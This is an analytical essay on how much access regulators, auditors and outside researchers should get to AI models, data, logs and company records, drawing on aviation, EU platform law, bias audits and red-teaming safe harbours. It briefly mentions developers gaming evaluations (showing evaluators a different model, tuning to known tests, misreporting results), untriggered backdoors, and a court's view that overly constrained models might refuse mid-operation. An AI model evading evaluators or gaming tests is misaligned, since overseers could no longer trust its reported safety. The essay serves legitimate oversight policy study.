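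The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had full legal authority over the 737 MAX, but Boeing largely certified the plane itself. FAA staff did not properly understand MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading and that contributed to both crashes. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. By then the FAA had taken back the job of issuing the certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery.

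Stein and colleagues count aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved, yet they estimate that only about 230 of the FAA's roughly 1,800 certification and inspection staff oversaw manufacturers and the people to whom the agency had delegated checks. A law can therefore put a public authority in charge without ensuring that its own officials do the checks. An AI regulator short of engineers would be just as tempted to let developers run the tests and send in the results.

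### Finding the staff

Stein and colleagues made a rough estimate of how many engineers would be enough. They divided the number of public staff who work on audits in other industries by those industries' revenue, then applied the same ratio to the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Same ratio applied to AI | Access to company information |
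|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | On demand |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | On demand |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | On suspicion |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | On suspicion |

They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI stays risky and concentrated in a few firms. The individual figures are rough. The nuclear estimate scales up from about 40 people, and the accounting figure leaves out the inspectors of the PCAOB, the body that oversees financial auditors. Revenue is also an odd guide to staffing, since an AI company's sales can double without doubling the number of models to test. A separate estimate by Stein and colleagues, built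 up from individual tasks, is probably more useful. It suggests that having experts try to draw dangerous abilities out of a single model could soon occupy 10 to 100 people for a month.

The US testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Stein and colleagues found average pay of $182,000 for a deep-learning engineer in 2024. At that rate, the centre's entire budget would pay about 55 engineers and leave nothing for computers.

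Stein and colleagues suggest charging the industry fees and keeping a pool of approved outside experts the authority can call in at short notice. They also point out that the work gets easier over time. Regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity learned from years of access how to write standard checks, and could then pass more of the auditing to private firms. That is a good argument for giving public authorities access early in an industry's life, though governments would have to do the hardest work while they have little experience.

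### New orders from above

A government can also change what its inspectors are for. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements. Its new remit also included assessing foreign rivals' systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

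Carvao (2025) read the new name as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reports a more hopeful view that the core mission continued and had support from both parties. The list of duties partly supports both views, because the centre kept its tests for dangerous abilities but also acquired an interest in the success of the companies it tests.

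Later events make the hopeful view harder to hold. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still has no permanent leader. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, two former officials said that the White House had become involved and that centre officials were now to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

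Supporters of public inspection can fairly reply that this centre is a poor test of their idea, because it cannot compel access and a secretary could change its remit by announcement. A regulator with statutory duties, leaders on fixed terms and income from industry fees would be harder to redirect, although politicians could still change the statute.

### When the government is also a customer

Governments buy AI as well as oversee it, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a serious dispute over the terms of use. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to recount the dispute. In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused,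 and in March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk and his department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

The courts have disagreed about whether he could do this. He had used two laws, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon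 demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

The dispute was about contract terms, and nobody in it accused the Pentagon of misusing what inspectors had learned, but it shows a conflict of interest within government. One part of a government may want a model to refuse certain requests while another part wants the refusals removed, and the second is a large customer that can punish the company. Under its 2025 remit, the US testing centre must also develop and conduct evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A company that expects those agencies to learn its weaknesses has a reason to show inspectors as little as the law allows.

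Nuclear power offers a partial answer. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the American nuclear industry until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI inspectorate could be similarly separate from military buyers, with a legal ban on passing inspection findings to procurement officials. That ban would be hard to keep absolute if inspectors found a model that could break into military networks.

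### What the public gets to see

If officials have the deepest access, everyone else depends on what they choose to publish. The recent American record is discouraging. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, made a similar complaint about a process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. The testing centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform.

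The need to keep safeguard details secret is a weak reason to hide a testing scheme's rules or general results. Government testing need not be secret. The US road safety agency, for example, publishes its crash-test data. Bank supervision is a less comfortable precedent, because examiners' ratings are confidential and Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not see the unresolved findings. Legislators can sometimes get answers that the public cannot. In August, Congress began asking why the testing centre's reports had stopped, but the centre was still not publishing them in November.

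## The case for direct access by researchers, journalists and civil society

Under either of the plans described so far, journalists and patients' groups would have to wait for an auditor or an official to release information. Unlike Congress, they cannot demand an explanation when a government centre stops publishing its reports. Supporters of direct public access want outsiders to be able to look for themselves, and most would keep audits and inspections as well. They argue that outsiders catch problems the professionals miss, because outsiders choose their own questions and have no obligations to the company.

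Raji, Xu and colleagues made this case in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), while legislators were drafting some of the first rules on AI audits. Academics, reporters and campaign groups had already exposed faults in software used in hiring, tenant screening, criminal justice and child welfare. Their work had led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls. But most of the proposed laws relied on audits that the audited company would commission, pay for and control.

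### Who chooses the question

An auditor hired by a company usually starts with the concerns of the company's customers and regulators. Raji and colleagues give the example of software for police forces. The developer tests for what the police want because they are the buyers. People in the neighbourhoods where officers use the software may worry about different errors, and the developer has little commercial reason to ask them.

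A company that sets the scope of an audit can keep it narrow. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired an auditor who reviewed the documents for just one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit the company controls in this way may be no better than a self-assessment.

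Public authorities can miss questions too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. It measured this only after outsiders had published a study of the problem, and found that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST already had access to the software, which companies submitted for testing. Deeper access would not have helped, because NIST had not asked the question.

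### What outsiders have found

Before NIST changed its mind, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades* (2018), a study that used only black-box access. They ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries through gender-classification services sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

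In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test to see whether publicity had made a difference. All three companies named in the first study had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The second test also included Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Their services misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. The comparison covers only five companies, so it cannot prove that publicity caused the improvement, but it does suggest that companies fix faults when outsiders publicly name the companies responsible.

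A more recent case involves Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so anyone could count them. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 requests and 20,000 images from the eight days to 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics. In 53% of the images someone was wearing very little, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified about 2% of the images as showing people who looked 18 or younger. AI Forensics' follow-up brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to other people's posts.

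Other outsiders counted the images at the same time. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of them apparently showing minors. The total works out at more than 11,000 an hour. The two figures cover different periods and may use different definitions, but both are in the thousands per hour.

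X added some safeguards after the outcry. AI Forensics found that the share of such images had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, although Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit ones. The organisation reported images of apparent minors to French regulators.

An auditor on an annual schedule could hardly have worked so fast. But the researchers could count the images only because Grok had published them. Most chatbots answer in private, so an outside researcher would have nothing to collect. People outside the company also couldn't tell from the images what its staff had known, or which safeguards they had considered and rejected.

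### What companies allow and publish

To study a proprietary chatbot, a researcher has to log in and try to make it fail. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

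A suspended researcher may lose the tool the rest of their work depends on, so the threat of suspension alone changes what people study and share. Some choose less sensitive problems, such as harmful text instead of harmful images. Others tell only a few friends what they have found. Knowing someone at the company also seems to help researchers get into its official access programme. This part of the evidence comes from informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues had with each other and with people they work with, so it shows that the problem exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

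*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Some offered researchers free or cheaper use of their models, but the companies chose whom to admit and could favour projects that suited their priorities or posed little commercial threat. Most did not say clearly when they had changed a model or its filters, so researchers who later got a different answer could not tell why. None gave access to training data or shared information about how people used its products.

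Some of this has changed. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing studies of how people use their chatbots, based on conversation data that only they hold. Both have also agreed to admit embedded assessors, as an earlier section described. These are improvements, but the companies still decide which usage figures to release and which assessors to admit, so a reporter or unaffiliated researcher with an awkward question gains little.

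Companies' published documents are also a poor substitute for access. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the average was 37 in the first edition, in 2023. It then rose to 58, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) put it at 40. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions and companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Companies usually publish results from their tests of a model's abilities and risks, but they say much less about their methods or whether the test questions had appeared in the training data, so outsiders can seldom check the results.

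The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index all scored near the middle. According to the index, this is because large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If that is right, voluntary disclosure will probably stay mediocre until a law or a scandal changes the incentives.

### Protecting people who test

Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour with two parts. The legal part would protect researchers from lawsuits, but only if they follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The technical part would protect their accounts from suspension. The US Justice Department already advises prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers. The proposal would extend this idea beyond security to research on any model behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, such as giving instructions for self-harm.

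The technical part is harder to run, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance. Or a company could keep suspending suspicious accounts but give researchers a clear and open way to appeal. Vouching would reduce favouritism only if the people who vouch are willing to do so for researchers they don't know.

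A second paper by Longpre and a larger group, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. Software companies have long had standard ways to receive reports of flaws, and often pay for them. The paper recommends a standard report form for AI flaws and company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs. It also recommends shared infrastructure for passing reports on, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's.

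Members of the public can also supply evidence without testing a system themselves. Raji and colleagues propose a national register where anyone could report harm from an AI system, so that auditors would know where to look. They cite research showing that complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. They also cite research that found people in poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets. An AI register would probably underrepresent these groups too, so it would need staff to look for cases among people who do not complain.

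### Europe's two routes to platform data

A safe harbour lets outsiders test a product but does not give them access to any records. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does provide for such access, and is the best working example of tiered public access. It applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* counts 28 such services. The act also requires these companies to pay for outside audits, separately from its rules for researchers.

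Article 40 of the act provides two routes to data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes both for applicants.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts, through a searchable library or an automated interface | Recommendation histories, internal documents |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated to a research organisation |
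| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is established |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | Studying systemic risks in the EU, or measures against them |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. To obtain non-public data, researchers must show that they

- belong to a research organisation;
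- are independent of commercial interests;
- have disclosed who funds the research;
- can keep the data secure and confidential;
- need the data they ask for, over the period they ask for;
- will use it to study systemic risks or the measures against them; and
- will publish the results free of charge.

An application that fails any of these conditions can be refused. According to *Researchers’ access to data*, guidance from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, the public-data route does not require the affiliation or the promise to publish, so campaign groups can use it. Neither route is designed for journalists.

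Researchers may apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision. That country is often Ireland, whose regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, said in its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) that it would decide for 15 of the 25 services then covered. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes only if it does not have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request. The Irish law firm Matheson notes that a platform can also challenge the request on appeal, that disputes may go to mediation, and that researchers can lose their access later.

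### How the European scheme has worked

The public-data route came first, and platforms have applied it unevenly. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, lists inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and faulty data among the early obstacles. X rejected about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to conference notes by Bruns, a media researcher. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a non-profit, complains that TikTok makes civil society researchers work in a "clean room" even for public data. The system checks every script they write, and they can take away only aggregated results.

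The European Commission can punish a platform that obstructs researchers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), for blocking researchers' access to public data, misleading users with blue ticks and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) also mentions promises that the Commission accepted from AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site. Scott (2026) reports in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that DSA fines now total €870 million, though most of that is unrelated to researchers.

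Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications. A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had still not approved any applications by mid-September (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

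One failed application shows why progress is slow. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal rules for enforcing its standards. The team applied to the Dutch regulator as soon as the official portal opened. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the application for failing five of the seven conditions.

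The team had failed even to prove that its members were researchers, although they worked full-time at two universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. The regulator also wanted more detail on security, independence from commercial interests, why the team needed the data and what it would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, because they treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure that needed a university's lawyers and security staff. They also say that, as citizens, they would not want weak safeguards for data this sensitive.

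That is a fair defence of the rules, and a first year is early to judge them. But outsiders measured the Grok scandal within about a week, without asking anyone's permission. Eighty working days is about four months, and a successful applicant would then have had to wait for the platform's reply. A scheme this slow suits research on lasting problems, such as how a recommendation system treats teenagers, but it could not have helped while the Grok images were spreading.

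The scheme is about to reach AI companies more directly. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first chatbot subject to the act's strictest rules. ChatGPT has 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Vetted researchers could then apply for non-public data about the risks ChatGPT poses, perhaps including records of how people use it. It is unclear how much they will get, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service.

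The rules could also change. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on the whole act, including the role of outside groups in enforcing it. Raji and colleagues had criticised the original plan for admitting only academics, whose interest in novel results may not match what affected communities need to know. They proposed also certifying journalists, law firms and public-interest groups. Britain is still debating a scheme for access to social media data. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that researchers there face significant barriers.

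### Privacy, misuse and gaming

The most serious objection concerns privacy, since chatbot users have not agreed to let researchers read their conversations. Platforms made a similar complaint about the European rules, and researchers replied that the same companies sell supposedly sensitive data. That is a good answer for social media posts but a weak one for private conversations. Academics are not always careful with data either. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a university researcher used an app to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy.

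Supporters of access therefore propose ways to study conversations without handing them over. One is the clean room, which is much easier to justify for private chats than for public posts. Harrington and Vermeulen also recommend asking users to donate their own conversations. Donors will differ from other users, and people who have asked about an embarrassing illness may be the least likely to volunteer.

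Wider access could also help criminals, because anyone can use a published method for defeating a safeguard. Advocates usually reply that criminals break the terms of service anyway, so bans on such testing mainly stop honest people. A safe harbour can also require researchers to tell the company about a flaw and give it time to fix it before publishing. These arguments are persuasive for most flaws, but less so for those that let a model give instructions for making a biological weapon, because the instructions are themselves dangerous and a later fix cannot recall them. Vetted specialists should probably do that kind of testing, even under a generous public scheme.

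Finally, a company can tune its product to pass a known test, or turn a good result into an advertisement. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, boasted of 100% accuracy in a test that used a method taken from the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal action over how it had collected images of people's faces.

Outsiders have an advantage over official auditors because they can use an ordinary account to ask new questions without giving notice. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner wards around the time of inspections. They also describe how repeated outside tests showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

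### The grid under this view

This view mainly concerns the right-hand column. The entries for professional auditors and authorities follow Raji and colleagues, who propose that an oversight board vet auditors and give them access through controlled interfaces. The entries for vetted researchers follow Harrington and Vermeulen, who recommend that researchers get access through an independent body instead of the company. The entries for the public combine several proposals, and no single author has endorsed them all.

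| | Public authorities | Accredited auditors | The public, including researchers and journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fuller access where the law provides it | Controlled access within the audit's scope | Published summary of sources, which EU law now requires; controlled access for vetted researchers |
| The model | Fuller access where the law provides it | Controlled access within the audit's scope | Black-box testing under a safe harbour; deeper structured access for vetted researchers |
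| The system around it (filters, system prompts, tools) | Fuller access where the law provides it | Controlled access within the audit's scope | Notice of changes to versions and filters; separate tests of filters for vetted researchers |
| Deployment logs | Fuller access where the law provides it | Controlled access within the audit's scope | Usage statistics and donated conversations; clean-room access for vetted researchers |
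| Company records and staff | Full audit reports and incident reports | Documents and interviews within the audit's scope | Transparency reports, summaries of all audits and a register of complaints |

The public would still see little of a company's internal records. A vetted researcher in Europe can ask for documents, but has no power to question the engineer who wrote them. When Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation, the public found out from the press. Journalists will continue to depend on leaks for such stories, whatever access the law gives researchers.

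## The case for limiting access to what an audit needs

Some auditors, academics and AI companies would start with the question an audit has to answer and give auditors access only to what helps answer it. Internal records, for example, are essential for finding out what a company knew, but matter much less for finding out whether its product harms people.

### Cathy O'Neil's defence of black-box audits

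Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs an algorithm-auditing company, thinks auditors can do their job without looking inside the model. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she replied to each of the five weaknesses of black-box audits listed in the paper by Casper and colleagues.

The first weakness was that nobody can try every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss unusual failures. O'Neil says she avoids guessing by getting all the historical data she can and looking at how the system treated real people. She does not try to understand the system, and doubts that even its programmers understand it.

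Casper and colleagues also complained that black-box auditors cannot study a system's parts separately, and that their findings give developers little help with repairs. O'Neil agrees with both points but does not consider them flaws, because an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, such as whether a healthcare algorithm treats Black patients badly. Finding the cause is a job for the engineers who will fix it. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would gain by finding problems, or by finding only the ones they could fix.

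The other two weaknesses concern a system's reasoning. A system might pass a statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. O'Neil accepts this as long as the system passes consistently, preferably on a whole set of tests. Casper and colleagues also warned that black-box methods of explaining a decision are often unreliable. O'Neil replies that explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense, and that auditors should test for harm instead.

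Her division of labour is sensible for software that scores job applicants or patients, because such software makes many similar decisions and leaves a record of each. It is much less convincing for rare and severe harms. A million harmless conversations would not show whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, and an unreleased model has no history to study. A backdoor may not have been triggered during the period the records cover.

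O'Neil also needs more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, although she rejects access to a model's internals. Her audits use non-public data that companies volunteer or regulators demand, so a journalist with an ordinary account could not repeat them. For the medical assistant in the earlier example, she would presumably want the deployment logs.

### What New York's hiring audits left out

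New York City has required this kind of audit since July 2023. Employers there need a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor before they can use automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75.

The auditor normally has to use historical data, which can have gaps, as Cen and Alur (2024) describe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Auditors are not allowed to infer an applicant's race or sex, so the comparison excludes anyone whose details the employer never recorded. The rules also let an audit leave out particular periods if the published summary discloses this. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and only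 nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months. Better drafting could fix some of these problems, but an auditor who relies on past decisions will always depend on what the company chose to record.

Cen and Alur would therefore let every auditor query the system. An auditor could then submit invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, whatever the employer's records contain. The answers come from the model actually in use. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse the same test on competing products.

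Cen and Alur accept that an auditor cannot learn from queries what a developer intended or how careful it was. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts provoking angry reactions were more likely than others to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify it.

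They suggest treating the audit as a statistical test to decide when an auditor needs more than queries. A rule-maker chooses what to presume and how often to tolerate a wrong verdict, and the amount of evidence required can then be calculated. The presumption works like the burden of proof in a trial. In the medical example, the company claimed a rate below 1 in 10,000, and one possible result was two dangerous conversations in a sample of 50,000. If the law presumes that the product meets the claim, two cases are far too few to disprove it. If the law presumes the opposite, two cases are slightly too many to prove the claim with 95% confidence, and the company has to produce more logs. The calculation is useful for anything an auditor can count, but it can't determine how many emails to read before deciding whether managers ignored a warning.

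### Minimally sufficient access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed giving outside researchers the least access that lets them do their work, which they called "minimally sufficient access". To find out how much that is, they divided access into five types:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes with output probabilities;
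- fine-tuning, or retraining the model on further examples;
- inspecting internals such as weights and activations;
- modifying those internals; and
- "meta" access to training data, related models and information about how the company built them.

They then recorded which types of access 66 AI safety papers had used, and interviewed 12 researchers.

| Research area | Papers | Access that at least some projects need |
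|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as users want) | 19 | Fine-tuning, related models and details of training |
| Evaluation | 15 | Sampling, some fine-tuning, related models and information about training data |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 25 | Inspecting and modifying weights and activations |
| Robustness (resistance to attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | Output probabilities, fine-tuning and gradients |

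The access needed therefore depends heavily on the question. Queries are often enough to measure what a model does, but explaining why it does so may require almost full access. Even a researcher who only needs queries has to know what they are querying. One author explained a model's behaviour by how they thought the company had trained it, and learned after publication that the company had used a different method.

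These results probably understate what outsiders need, because the papers show what access researchers used, not what they would have used if they could. Company researchers studied only their own organisation's models in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics did so in one of their 18. Seven of the interviewees said access was a major factor in which projects went ahead. The light access in evaluation papers may partly reflect what evaluators could get. Interviewees also expected queries to become less adequate as models improved.

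Bucknall and Trager argued for minimal access, but they wanted companies to expand trusted researchers' access to include output probabilities, fine-tuning, better information about models, and older versions that stayed available after a new release. Under their principle, an auditor looking for a backdoor could still ask for the weights.

### What developers want to protect

AI companies have good commercial reasons to share as little as possible. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor that learned of one such improvement could save a lot of money. The paper also lists less respectable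 motives, such as hiding the use of copyrighted data or showing evaluators a different version of the model from the one on sale.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's view of how to limit assessors' access. It distinguishes three jobs for outsiders. They can check whether the company's tests support its conclusions, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. Checking the company's conclusions mainly requires documents, while independent testing requires more time with the model. In every case, the Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary" and companies to protect training data and model weights.

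The Forum also points to the time and computing power that audits take. Repeating all of a company's tests takes a lot of both, so assessors more often repeat those with surprising results or results close to a danger threshold. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but it is riskier if the company has misreported a result that looks unremarkable, because assessors are unlikely to repeat that test. Reviews of a safety argument work best when reviewers can question the developers repeatedly, which also takes up the developers' time.

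In April 2026, industry groups responding to the European Commission's draft rules for evaluating general-purpose AI models argued for tighter limits on access. The draft let the Commission ask for source code, weights and any access that a company's employees have. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected most strongly to sharing weights. Regulators expect developers to guard weights closely, and spies and criminals want to steal them. BSA argued that if the EU can demand them, governments with weaker security or hostile aims may do the same. It thought the Commission could work through a controlled interface, joint testing or a secure environment run by the developer.

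BSA makes a strong case against letting copies of the weights leave the company, but a weaker one against deep access in general, because an evaluator could examine the weights in the kind of secure environment BSA suggests.

In its submission *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe, another technology trade group, asked the Commission to start with documents, query the model if those were not enough, and seek deeper access only as a last resort. It also worried that an expert who evaluates several competitors might accidentally reveal a trade secret, or give every company the same security advice, so that an attack on one would work on the others.

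Auditors can spread knowledge between companies without breaking a confidentiality agreement. An auditor who has studied five companies' filters will probably recognise a good idea at the sixth, and may find it hard to give advice that doesn't draw on the other five. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. They offer no measurements, but the comparison is reasonable. Banning auditors from evaluating competing companies would also stop them from comparing those companies' figures.

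Both trade groups also opposed letting the Commission switch off a company's records of evaluators' activity, because those records help to detect misuse. But the records could also show the company the evaluators' test questions. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the company could then use the questions in training, and that some questions about cyberattacks may be dangerous to reveal. BSA's suggestion of a jointly agreed method of record-keeping is a plausible compromise if it can hide the questions from the company.

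### The grid under this view

The grid below combines the positions of O'Neil, the academics and the industry groups, none of whom has endorsed all of it. Each entry is a starting point that could change depending on the particular question.

| | Public authorities | Accredited auditors | The public, including researchers and journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Answers to specific queries; samples if the question is about the data | Answers to specific queries; samples if the question is about the data | General description |
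| The model | Queries; internals only as a last resort | Queries; output probabilities or fine-tuning if the question requires them | Ordinary use of the product; a research interface for trusted researchers |
| The system around it (filters, system prompts, tools) | Tests of the whole product; separate tests of filters if the question is about safeguards | Tests of the whole product; separate tests of filters if the question is about safeguards | Ordinary use of the product |
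| Deployment logs | All records relevant to the suspected harm | All records relevant to the suspected harm | Published results |
| Company records and staff | Documents first; more if the question is about the company's conduct | Test methods and results | Summary of the audit |

The entries for deployment logs follow O'Neil, who wants as much historical data as she can get. The industry groups focus on protecting code and weights, but a company that welcomed her argument about internals might still resist her request for data.

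### Who decides what is enough

The main objection to this view is that the audited company should not decide how much access is sufficient. It knows its systems best, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavorable finding. In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework".

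Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, complain that companies and agencies mostly grant data on their own terms, and argue that the needs of the audit should determine access. Their simulated audits of software for predicting reoffending and healthcare coverage made only a simple comparison between groups, the sort of outcome test O'Neil favours. Cutting down or anonymising individual records could still make the results unreliable, so an auditor may receive too little data even for a test this simple.

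Auditors cannot always say in advance what access they will need. A workable version of minimal access would let them request more during the audit and have someone outside the company settle disputes quickly. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could decide what each project needs. Casper and colleagues propose a process for developers to challenge particular requests and have them adjudicated.

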